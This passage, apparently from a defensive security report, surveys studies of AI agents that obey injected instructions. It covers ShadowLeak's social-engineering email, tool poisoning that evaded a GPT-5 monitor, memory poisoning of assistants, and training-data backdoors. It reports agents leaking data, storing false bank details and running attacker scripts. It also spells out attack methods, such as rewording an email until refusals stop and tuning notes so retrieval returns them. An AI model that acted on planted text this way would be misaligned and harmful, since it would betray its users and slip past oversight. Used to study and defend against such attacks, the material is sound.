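The email that OpenAI published in March combines several of these mechanisms. It opens by claiming an earlier agreement, reminding the reader of materials they supposedly asked about at a meeting the previous Thursday. It then lists three tasks. Two of them, finishing some job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance department, are normal for an email about restructuring. The third involves finding an employee's name and address. After listing the tasks, the email claims that the assistant has full authority. It also claims that the compliance system receiving the details is approved and that submitting them is part of the job.

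Only the email itself supports these claims. It reads as ordinary business because all but a small part of it would be unremarkable in any office, and because office workers are used to unexplained compliance steps. The personal details it mentions really were in the inbox, so an assistant that looked for them would find that part of the email confirmed.

In *ShadowLeak*, Radware, the security company that found the attack, describes repeatedly rewording the attack email. ChatGPT refused the first versions, which plainly asked it to send the data out, and it also refused when the email claimed that the user had asked for this. The versions that worked added pressure to finish the report, assurances that the data was public and the destination safe, and encouragement to keep trying after a failure. Radware says it was relatively easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate, and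 harder to get the agent to carry out a suspicious command. To do that, the researchers studied the agent's tools and the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed.

OpenAI's 50 per cent success rate applies to a specific setup. The user had connected Gmail to Deep Research, ChatGPT's mode for long research tasks, which could also open web addresses without asking. The inbox contained a real email with the employee's details, and the user had made the broad request about new employees. Radware reports 100 per cent in repeated tests with the same request. Neither company gives the number of attempts, and Radware had several versions of the email, so they may not have tested the same text. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025 and says that OpenAI had fixed it by early August. Because the product has since changed, OpenAI's figure is not a valid estimate for a current assistant.

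OpenAI concludes from cases like this that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretexts. Early injections could be bare commands, but attackers changed their approach as models became less likely to obey them. Damianakis and Psounis provide some independent support. They examined 4,000 attack templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. Of these, 67 per cent used social engineering, compared with 29 per cent of the templates in standard test collections.

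However, 76 per cent of the competition templates also imitated trusted formatting, and only about 2 per cent of the distinct submissions achieved their goal, so the figures mostly show what attackers tried. The same researchers found social engineering in only two of the 13 publicly disclosed attacks on real products that they classified. That set is small and skewed towards systems with many tools, but it still gives testers a reason to try forged formatting and blunt commands as well as polite business emails.

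### False statements in a tool's description

In an attack that security researchers call tool poisoning, a false tool description can lead the model to infer that the tool is the right way to handle some situation. The owner may never read the description. In the log, the attack would appear as a call that the owner's task did not need, with a justification that closely follows the description.

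Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, studied whether a malicious tool's influence on an agent lasts through a long session. Their attacker publishes the tool through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and can also plant text in material that the agent may retrieve. The attacker can't see the victim's agent, its model or the exact requests, but knows the general kind of task and can use other models to prepare the attack. The attacker wants the agent to call the malicious tool whenever a chosen condition arises, however late in the session. The condition is a piece of planted text in one version of the attack and a contradiction between tool results in the other.

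Ordinary tool poisoning often failed this test. In a task of 20 rounds, its success rate fell to near zero for most models as the session went on. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the agent's written reasoning had stopped mentioning the condition as the context grew. To check this, they wrote the first words of the reasoning themselves and included a reference to the condition. The success rate for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, then rose from zero to about 90 per cent.

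SEAL is their method for keeping the influence going without such help. They tested it in seven scenarios, with the condition arising at a different round each time. The paper's percentages correspond to these counts of runs in which the agent called the malicious tool:

| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned description | 4 of 52 | 38 of 52 |
| SEAL, set off by planted text | 39 of 52 | 47 of 52 |
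| SEAL, set off by a contradiction | 41 of 52 | 40 of 52 |

The improvement on Qwen is large. On Llama, ordinary poisoning already worked in most runs and the contradiction version barely improved on it, so how quickly the influence fades depends heavily on the model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Qwen's more extensive later training may help it ignore injected instructions. They also report that the planted-text version worked on models it had not been prepared on, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the contradiction version transferred less well. All these results concern whether the agent called the tool, and the attacker decides what the tool would then do with the firm's data.

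The researchers tested GPT-5 as a monitor. They gave it the user's task, the tool results, the agent's reasoning and the planned call, and asked it to block unjustified changes of tool. In every scenario, it missed at least two thirds of the successful attacks that used planted text, and in one scenario it blocked half of the harmless runs. The agent's reasoning looked sensible because the false description had given it a sensible reason to change tools. A reviewer at the firm could make the same mistake, for example by accepting a call to a "bank format converter" before each payment because the log includes a reason for converting the format.

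### Telling persuasion from permission

The invoice assistant can't protect itself by ignoring everything in its emails. As *RAISED* (2026) points out, tool results may legitimately contain instructions, such as a request to confirm something with a code sent to the inbox. When a real supplier changes banks, its email may mention a conversation with the owner and ask for a quick update, and an attacker can write exactly the same email.

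The check that separates persuasion from permission is whether the firm can confirm the authority for the action outside the text that claims it. Damianakis and Psounis list this among the countermeasures to social engineering. It works the same way for each of the mechanisms, although the place to look differs:

| What the text claims | Where the firm can check | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
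| The finance director approved the new account | An approval that the director entered in the payment system | A forwarded message that quotes the approval |
| The owner agreed to the change last week | The owner, who sees the full account number and the sender's address | The assistant's summary of the thread |
| The assistant has often made such changes | The application's own record of tool calls | A history included in the email |
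| The supplier's contact has confirmed the change by phone | A call to the number on file before the thread began | A call to a number that the same sender supplied |
| Payments have to go through this tool's service | The firm's agreement with its bank | The tool's description |

The right-hand column matters because an attacker who controls one text can often make a second one match it. The phone number is the most likely trap for this firm. If the assistant corrected it at the sender's request on Monday, a call on Thursday will reach the attacker, and the log will show a completed check. Confirmation counts only if it comes through a channel the sender could not have changed.

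The same check covers false information that contains no instruction. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a paper on training agents to behave safely, lists "action without verification" as a failure separate from injection. An agent fails this way when it acts on an unreliable claim without testing it or getting the required confirmation. An attacker can exploit this failure by putting a false account number on an otherwise ordinary invoice.

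A tester can use two cases to find out whether an assistant responds to an email's style or to the firm's record of approval. In the first, a fluent and friendly email asks to change the bank details for a payment, and the firm has no approval on record. In the second, the email making the request is curt and badly written, but the owner has already entered the approval. The assistant should hold the first payment and make the second. If it does the reverse, it is acting on the email's style. If it makes both payments, it isn't checking for approval. The tester should also look in the log for the step where ordinary software checked the approval record, since a model that has only been told to verify changes may accept the email's own assurances as verification. Filters on incoming mail are a weak substitute for this check, because a fraudulent request and a genuine one can have the same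 wording.

### Where the influence ends

In a long session, an application may replace older text with a summary. The summary could keep the attacker's claim but drop its source, so that "an outside sender says the supplier has changed banks" becomes "the supplier has changed banks". An auditor should check what the application does when the context fills up, and whether its summaries record who said what.

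A new session removes the influence unless something brings it back. The attacker's email may still be in the inbox, and the application reloads a poisoned tool description whenever it offers the tool. The assistant may also find its own replies in the sent folder. If it told the sender on Monday that it had updated the account, it can take that reply as a precedent on Tuesday. The reply is more convincing than anything the attacker could have forged because it came from the firm. A changed supplier record also persists. If the assistant saved the new account in its long-term notes, it may treat the account in the next session as something the firm already knows.

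## Checking an assistant's long-term memory for planted instructions

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false facts or instructions in the notes that an assistant keeps between sessions. Software outside the model saves these notes and later puts some of them back into the context, where the model reads them alongside the user's request.

### How notes get in and come back

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways of writing notes to memory. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model saves a note by calling a memory tool during the conversation. In systems such as Mem0, a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep. That program may run later, when the attacker's text is already part of the record.

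Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list four events that can lead an agent to write a note:

- Text in the context explicitly asks the assistant to remember something.
- The system prompt contains a standing policy, such as saving anything important, and the model judges that new information fits it.
- The context fills up or the session ends, and the application condenses the conversation into notes.
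- The agent finishes a task and turns the steps it took into a reusable procedure.

An attacker can exploit all of these. An email that contains new bank details may get into the notes even if it doesn't ask anyone to save them, because the policy requires the assistant to keep supplier information up to date. A claim repeated several times in different words can look important when the application condenses the session. Planted procedures are especially dangerous because the agent follows them step by step. Hermes, an agent that refines its procedures with use, treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so a planted step can become more firmly established with each use.

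Assistants also differ in how they bring notes back. ChatGPT puts all of them into the context. Other systems have a second model pick the relevant ones, or search for notes that resemble the user's request. For such a search, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system compares two lists a and b by their cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

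The result is close to 1 when the texts mean similar things, and the system returns the notes with the highest scores. An attacker can therefore make a planted note more likely to be returned by wording it like the request that should trigger it. Pulipaka and colleagues automated this rewording without access to the victim's memory. They needed only a plausible list of future requests, which anyone can guess for a firm that pays invoices.

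### The chance that a planted note does harm

A planted note has to pass four stages before it does harm. The assistant writes it down. The note stays in the store without anyone deleting or correcting it. The system retrieves it in a session where it matters, and the assistant acts on it. The chance of harm is the product of the chances at each stage, where the bar means "given that":

P(harm) = P(written) × P(kept | written) × P(retrieved | kept) × P(acted on | retrieved)

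Suppose the attacker's email claims that a supplier has changed banks. For illustration, assume an 80 per cent chance that the assistant saves the new account in its notes on that supplier, a 90 per cent chance that the note is still there when the next invoice arrives, a 90 per cent chance that the system then retrieves it, and a 60 per cent chance that the assistant pays the account in the note. The chance that the payment goes to the attacker's account is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 39 per cent. A check that cut the chance of saving the account from 80 to 10 per cent would reduce this to about 5 per cent.

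That calculation covers one payment, and the firm may pay this supplier every week. Once the note is in place, each payment has a 54 per cent chance of going wrong (0.9 × 0.6). If the payments were independent and the note stayed, the chance that at least one of four payments went wrong would be 0.72 × (1 − 0.46⁴), or about 69 per cent. The payments wouldn't be fully independent, since an assistant that ignores the note once will probably ignore it again. But even a note that rarely takes effect can do a lot of damage over many payments if nobody removes it.

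### From demonstration to marketing

Greshake and colleagues carried out their memory attack on a mock assistant. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used outside content to plant false information in the long-term memory of a commercial product, Google's Gemini.

In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were doing something similar for profit. The companies were planting recommendations in assistants' memories so that the assistants would favour them in later conversations, without users knowing why. Neither case involved diverting a payment, but Microsoft's report matters because it describes businesses looking for customers, not researchers testing a product. Pulipaka and colleagues found in their tests that commercial manipulation was among the easiest kinds of memory to plant, while false personal details and instructions to send out data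 tended to be harder.

### What assistants write down

Pulipaka and colleagues gave their attacker about the same access as the firm's attacker has. The attacker could put text in a document that the user would show the assistant, but could not see or change its memory, its settings or the later conversation. The researchers created 700 test cases by combining documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories about the user. The memory would change what the assistant said in 500 cases and what an agent did in the other 200. All the cases used the same reusable wording, which the researchers found by having one language model propose versions while another explained why they failed.

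When the model wrote its own notes, GPT-5.4 saved 97 per cent of the planted memories meant to influence its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5 per cent. An attack adapted from earlier work, which hid the false memory in an invented user review, succeeded only 3 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4. A product that withstands a published attack may therefore do badly against a tuned one.

The software around the model also matters. GPT-5.5 saved 91.5 per cent of the action memories through its own tool, but a separate memory program saved only 46.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 also did better in setups that imitated Claude's and Gemini's way of presenting documents and memory tools. The researchers then took some of the attacks that had succeeded in their tests and tried them on the public web versions, where ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. These counts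 show that the attack works on real products, but they don't measure its usual success rate because the researchers used only attacks that had already succeeded.

To isolate the effect of the software, Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. They used 3,240 test cases, with text planted in places such as emails, web pages and files. OpenClaw saved the planted text to memory in 34 per cent of cases and Hermes in 67 per cent. The gap was widest for false facts that contained no instruction, which OpenClaw saved 8 per cent of the time and Hermes 65 per cent. Hermes has a standing policy of saving much more freely, and it condenses its notes after only 2,200 characters.

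Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) ran the experiment closest to the invoice firm's case. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, they describe GhostWriter, an attack on an office assistant that handles email and calendars. In their main example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, the assistant notes the new address, and the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker. They tested 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, each with four fairly cheap models, after letting every agent build up notes from a simulated working week.

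The agents stored the planted content in about 98 per cent of attempts. Most of these systems save nearly everything they receive and few try to judge it, so the high rate is less alarming than it sounds. The two systems that scored below 100 per cent, Mem0 and ExpeL, rewrite material before saving it and sometimes lose the attacker's intended meaning.

### What the system keeps and retrieves

An assistant's memory may contain a planted note that never comes up again. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked planted notes through 155 sequences of tasks, with each task in its own session. They added the attacker's text to a single tool result, then had the agent carry out ordinary banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Before they tuned the attack, four of the five memory systems stored some version of the text nearly every time. But Graphiti, which keeps a network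 of facts, retrieved planted content in only 33 per cent of later tasks, compared with 90 per cent for A-MEM, which keeps linked notes. In one banking task that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only short extracted facts that did not include it.

A planted note also competes with more entries for retrieval when the memory is fuller. The researchers loaded each system with about 48 harmless conversations before starting a sequence that mixed all four kinds of work. For Letta, which keeps some notes permanently in the context, the retrieval rate fell from 56 to 8 per cent, and the attack never took effect in a later task. Memora, which links extracted facts to the original sessions, did worse. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in only 5 per cent of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45 per cent of the sequences.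 The second figure matters more for an action such as a bank transfer, because a single success can cause the harm.

Planted notes don't reliably lose their effect with use. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) measured how often a planted rule still worked after five harmless sessions. With OpenClaw, the success rate of a rule about copying emails to the attacker fell from 37 to 10 per cent. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rate for a rule about inviting the attacker to calendar events fell only from 97 to 93 per cent.

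Planted content can also multiply. If the agent acts on a bad note, the record of that session may become a new note, which looks like a precedent. At the invoice firm, a payment to the wrong account could leave a note that the firm has paid this account before. In 40 per cent of the later sessions in which A-MEM returned planted content, at least some of it came from notes the system had written or rewritten after the original attack.

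### What the assistant acts on

In Leong's *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), the attacker places documents in a collection that the agent searches. One looks like a compliance memo and requires the agent to forward all outgoing email to an outside address. In the first session, the user asks the agent to find compliance rules and save them, so a high rate of saving the planted rule is partly built into the test. After two unrelated sessions, the user asks for a draft email about a project. Leong ran the test with simulated tools on 29 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using the companies' online services.

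Seven models sent mail to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. Most of Anthropic's models rarely stored the forwarding rule, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 named the attacker's address only in security warnings. GPT-5.4 stored the rule in all 40 of its runs but sent no email to anyone, since the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content and asked the model to send the email, it sent mail to the attacker in all 20 runs. In this version, GPT-5.6-sol also did so in 5 of 20 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20, though neither had in 40 runs of the earlier version.

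A planted note can stay harmless until somebody asks for a related task. Pulipaka and colleagues found this when they put planted memories into new sessions. Once the system had retrieved a memory meant to trigger an action, agents followed it in 60 to 89 per cent of sessions on a related subject, depending on the model, but in only 6 to 17 per cent of unrelated ones. The researchers think planted memories work best when they look like useful background, because the assistant can follow them and still do what the user asked. A changed account number fits that description, because the assistant still pays the right invoice in the right amount and the owner sees a completed task.

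A planted instruction can also work more often in later sessions than in the one where the agent first reads it. Huang and colleagues had users ask an agent about a text, PDF or image with a rule planted in the middle. They tested OpenClaw and Claude Code on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the Claude Code results do not show how Anthropic's own models behave. When Claude Code ran on Qwen3-Max, it leaked data in 6 per cent of the sessions in which it read the planted text, but in 70 per cent of later sessions with a poisoned memory. A test that covered only the first session would have missed the higher rate.

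### Writing rates compared with later action

The studies differ in what they count as later action, so the last column of this table matters as much as the percentages.

| Study | Planted note written | Later action | What the later figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues, notes aimed at actions | 6.5–97%, depending on the model | 60–89% | Sessions on a related subject, once the system had retrieved the note |
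| Leong, models served online | In every run for 17 of 29 models | 18 of 29 models leaked at least once | All runs with the request for a draft |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | Cases in which the agent had written the note |
| Dash and colleagues, Hermes | 67% | 65% | Cases in which the agent had written the note |
| Torres and colleagues | About 98% | About 60% | Requests chosen to bring up the note |
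| Huang and colleagues, OpenClaw | 74% | 56% | Later sessions with a poisoned memory |
| Huang and colleagues, Claude Code | 67% | 82% | Later sessions with a poisoned memory |
| Yang and colleagues, before tuning | 61–99%, depending on the memory system | 8–21% | All later tasks in the sequence |

Yang and colleagues' figures are low partly because the denominator includes tasks that had little to do with the attacker's aim. The attack's wording also mattered. When they tuned the text to each memory system, the share of later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim rose from 15 to 46 per cent for Letta, but only from 8 to 9 per cent for Graphiti.

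Dash and colleagues compared two agents that differ mainly in how readily they save notes and how they load them. Hermes puts its stored notes into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves notes only when the model calls a search tool. The features that help Hermes remember its user's affairs also make it easier to attack. Multiplying the writing and action rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for Hermes.

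Multiplying the published rates for each stage can give a misleading overall rate, however. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote 97 per cent of the action memories, the system retrieved 98 per cent of them for related requests, and the model then acted on 83 per cent. The product is 79 per cent, but the highest start-to-finish rate they report for such attacks, across all models, is 66 per cent. They measured the later stages on a common set of planted memories instead of the ones each model had written. An auditor who wants an overall figure should follow the same memories through all four stages.

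### Recording where a note came from

Scanning notes for suspicious wording works poorly as a defence. Dash and colleagues tried four detectors built for prompt injection. The best one caught 68 per cent of the memory attacks and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts, but it caught only 43 per cent of attacks that contained no obvious instruction. Another caught 23 per cent and flagged more than half of the harmless texts. Retraining or adapting three of the detectors for memory attacks barely improved the overall results. When Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for injections in emails, it caught 85 per cent of the bluntly worded ones but only 6 per cent of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

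A false account number looks like a true one, so the firm has to judge a note by its source. The application should attach a provenance record to every note, listing the message or document it came from, the sender, the date, the original wording and anyone who approved the note. Ordinary software has to write this record because the model may confuse its sources. If the application merges two notes, the new note should include the sources of both.

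With that record, the application can keep outsiders' claims apart from users' wishes. "The owner wants invoices paid on Fridays" belongs among the user's preferences only if the owner said so in their own session. "The supplier has a new account" goes into a separate list of claims, with the name of whoever made it. Without this separation, an attacker can gain a lot by writing in the user's voice. On Claude Code, Huang and colleagues got 83 per cent of planted rules into memory when they wrote them in the first person, as if the user were asking, but only 48 per cent when the wording was impersonal. On OpenClaw, the style made almost no difference.

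Claims that could do harm should go into quarantine, where the assistant can show them to the owner but can't use them until somebody approves them. Dash and colleagues recommend provenance, separate handling of sources and quarantine, but they did not test any of these measures.

The nearest test is AM-Sentry, a defence that Torres and colleagues built against their own attack. A language model scores each candidate note, and ordinary code decides whether to save it. One version calculates risk as

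V = type × (1 − origin)

and rejects the note if V reaches 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction from a stranger therefore scores 0.8 and fails. A stranger's change of contact details scores only 0.08, and the highest possible score for contact details from any source is 0.1. The code also requires a minimum usefulness score, but a detail that the model considers essential passes that test even with no trust in its source. This version of AM-Sentry would probably save the false bank details. A firm that uses such a scheme should give payment details the highest type score.

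In the strictest version, one model judges whether a note could change the agent's behaviour, and a second checks whether somebody has manipulated the first. This version let through an average of 15 per cent of the planted notes on three of the four models, but 77 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. Torres and colleagues then also screened notes as the system retrieved them, which reduced the attack success rate to below 12 per cent on average for the three models and to 20 per cent for Llama.

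The defence made the agent only slightly less useful in the researchers' tests. With one memory system, the match between the agent's answers and the reference answers fell by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Llama also rejected many legitimate notes. These figures are probably the best case, because the researchers chose the scoring weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence.

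### Asking before storing

Some notes are too dangerous for the assistant to save on its own judgement. For the firm, these are notes that change where money goes or what the assistant may do without asking. A planted note that the owner no longer wants to confirm payments under £1,000 could do more damage than a single false account number.

Huang and colleagues used the rule about calendar invitations to test the weak form of this check, in which the prompt tells the model to ask first. They placed a reminder before and after the user's request, telling the agent to get confirmation before saving rules from outside sources or disclosing information on the basis of stored rules. The rate at which Claude Code saved the rule fell from 83 to 7 per cent for PDFs, but only from 97 to 84 per cent for plain text. Once a rule was in memory, the reminder made practically no difference, and Claude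 Code followed the rule in 97 per cent of sessions with or without it. Accuracy on the users' ordinary questions changed little and mostly improved.

Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find better warnings for the system prompt. With these warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none of the planted memories meant to change what the assistant says, even when the attacker adapted the text to the warning. Kimi-K2.6, an open model, saved them at a rate of 6 per cent under the original attack and 65 per cent under the adapted one. The warnings interfered little with ordinary use, because all the models still saved notes when users asked for them directly.

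A stronger version takes the decision away from the model. Ordinary software would block any write to the payment fields until the owner approves it on a screen that shows the full account number and the source of the claim. None of these studies tested that design with real users, so we don't know how often people would approve a false change out of habit. If the rule covers only payments and permissions, the owner should see few prompts, since suppliers rarely change banks. If every new note needed approval, the owner would soon stop reading the prompts.

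The application can also filter notes when the assistant recalls them. Leong tested a filter that removes instructions about where to send mail, along with any email address that isn't in the user's current message. On three open models, it cut successful attacks from 100 per cent to zero while leaving the recall tool available. Leong calls it a proof of concept and says an attacker could defeat it by disguising the address. The firm could similarly remove account numbers from recalled notes and have the payment tool take them from an approved supplier record. Using that record is one of the general limits on actions that apply whatever the memory contains.

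Removing the recall tool blocked the attack on eight of the nine open models in Leong's main comparison, and the attack on the ninth didn't succeed again in a later run. But when Leong tried other models on Amazon's servers, three of them found the instruction again in the document collection. One, Mistral Large 3, sent mail to the attacker in 39 of 40 runs. Leong didn't measure how well the models did tasks that need memory, but an invoice assistant that can't recall its suppliers would be less useful.

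### Testing across sessions

A firm can test its own assistant with an invented supplier and a copy of the payment tool that records calls without moving money.

1. Fill the memory with several weeks of ordinary notes, since results from an empty memory may not carry over.
2. Put a false account for the invented supplier into each source that the assistant reads, one source at a time, and give it a normal task that involves reading that source. Then end the session.
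3. Open the memory store and read what it contains. Write down whether the false account is there and whether the note says who claimed it.
4. Run several unrelated sessions, then check the store again for the original note and any copies.
5. Start a new session, remove the planted source, and ask for the payment in the words that the owner would use. Record whether the system retrieves the note and which account the assistant tries to pay.
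6. Repeat the whole test several times, and run it without the planted text for comparison.

The third step guards against a misleading log. Three of the models Leong tested called the save tool in most runs but never stored the attacker's address, so a count of save calls would have overstated the problem. Understating it is more dangerous. Leong's earlier tests made some models look safe because a fault in the memory tool stored only a label instead of the rule. GPT-5.1 sent mail to the attacker in 10 of 10 runs with the fault repaired, and in none when Leong put the fault back on the same day. The current results, from October 2026, replace the earlier ones.

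Leong's first screening of 21 models found no leaks in 210 runs because the document collection was empty, so the agents never saw the attack. A tester who gets a perfect result should first check that the assistant read the planted text, then that it could save and recall a genuine note. The test request also has to ask for the whole action, because an assistant that is asked only to prepare a payment for review may look safe until someone tells it to pay.

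### Rolling back

Rolling back means returning the memory to an earlier state that the firm trusts. The application has to save dated copies of the store and keep a history of every change, because an overwritten note can't be recovered from the current version. None of these studies tested rollback as a defence, so its effect on the assistant's usefulness is unknown. The firm loses at least the genuine notes saved since the chosen date, unless someone can use the provenance records to restore them one by one.

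Deleting the bad note may not be enough, because the assistant may have copied its content into other notes. Yang and colleagues found such copies. They compared the store just before and just after the attack session to identify the original planted notes, then looked for planted content in notes that the system wrote or changed later. An auditor can use the same method to find the last clean copy of the store. The search should also cover saved procedures and the supplier record, since the assistant may have copied the false account there too.

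Before restoring the assistant's memory, the firm should stop payments to the affected supplier and move the attacker's email somewhere the assistant can't read it. Otherwise, the assistant may read the email again and write the same note.

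## Protecting training data and user feedback from planted behaviour

A firm that finds a false account number in its assistant's notes can delete it. If the assistant learned in training to accept such accounts, deleting notes will not remove the behaviour, because it is in the model's weights.

An attacker can influence a model's weights through three sources of training data. Developers pretrain the model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, some of which an outsider may have supplied. Some developers also train on users' ratings, so that the model produces more of what people rate highly.

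Microsoft faced this problem publicly in March 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research apologised for its offensive tweets, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Everyone could see what had gone wrong with Tay, but a careful attacker would plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns together with a trigger and shows only when the trigger is present.

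Two rates describe how well a backdoor works:

attack success rate = P(planted action | trigger present)

false trigger rate = P(planted action | trigger absent)

The attacker wants the model to take the planted action nearly every time the trigger appears and almost never otherwise. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, came close to this when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to take actions such as transferring money or changing a password. Their triggers included place names, a range of network addresses, the language of the text and a formal tone. A firm that tested such a model on ordinary invoices would see nothing unusual unless one of them contained the trigger.

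The term "virtual prompt injection", which dates from 2023, causes some confusion because it refers to a kind of backdoor. A model with this backdoor behaves as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the prompt whenever a certain subject comes up. The instruction isn't in the context, so searching for it there would find nothing.

### How much public text an attacker would need

Researchers long described pretraining attacks by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controls. This made large models look safe, since even 0.1 per cent of their training text is an enormous amount. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage is the right measure. Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

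The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. They measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

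The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn, and the researchers suggest that this may offset the dilution.

Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The researchers also measured the gibberish at the end of pretraining, before the further training that turns a model into a product.

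The attacker still has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted on other people's websites. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4 per cent had a comment section. The researchers simulated the posting so as not to pollute real sites. About 71.9 per cent of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality:

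0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 comments. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting. But the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while these comments averaged fewer than 40 words and appeared on pages about something else. Neither study shows that 250 comments would be enough. The researchers also examined online advertisements, which didn't work because their content never reached the extracted text.

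The attacker also has to wait. The text must be online when a crawler visits, and a developer must then train, refine and release a model before the attacker can tell whether any of the text affected it.

### From a planted phrase to a planted action

The invoice firm is worried about a payment, so it needs to know whether poisoned web text can make an agent act, and not only produce gibberish, which is easy to measure. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, at most 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then trained the models, using only clean data, to be agents that run commands on a computer. The planted action was to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

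| Planted behaviour | Poisoned documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a rare string (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | Worked at every model size, measured at the end of pretraining |
| Running the script after a rare string (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run |
| Running the script after a rare string (Hu and colleagues) | About 500,000 | 10.5% of prompts |
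| Running the script when the request mentions a certain kind of file path (Hu and colleagues) | About 500,000 | 92.7% of prompts |

The percentages are for the 4-billion-parameter model after all its later training. A prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries, so the rate for a single try is lower.

The 250-document result is therefore poor evidence that 250 documents could plant an action. Ten times as many barely worked here. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try about 385 million pages to get 500,000 documents into the training data through comments. Nobody yet knows whether planting an action takes a fixed number of documents, as planting gibberish did, or a fixed share of the data. Commercial models may be easier to attack, though, because they are far larger than the models tested, and success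 with the file-path trigger rose with size, from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest.

The least conspicuous documents were also the most effective. Some of the poisoned documents were fake transcripts in which an agent ran the command. The rest stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts when it used prose and 3.2 per cent when it used transcripts. Hu and colleagues think the prose gives the model a false belief about what a situation requires, and that later training teaches the model to use tools but doesn't correct the belief.

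The file path is a worrying trigger because the user's own request contains it, so the attacker doesn't have to send anything once the agent is in use. A supplier's name could trigger the invoice assistant in the same way, though this experiment didn't involve payments.

### Poisoned examples for fine-tuning

A firm has more reason to worry about fine-tuning, where the sets are smaller and it may collect the examples from its own inbox. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. The amount of clean data again made little difference. They fitted this equation to the results:

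attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the equation gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other equations would fit nearly as well, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to another model. When they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German after a trigger, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80 per cent. In sets of 1,000, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the weights.

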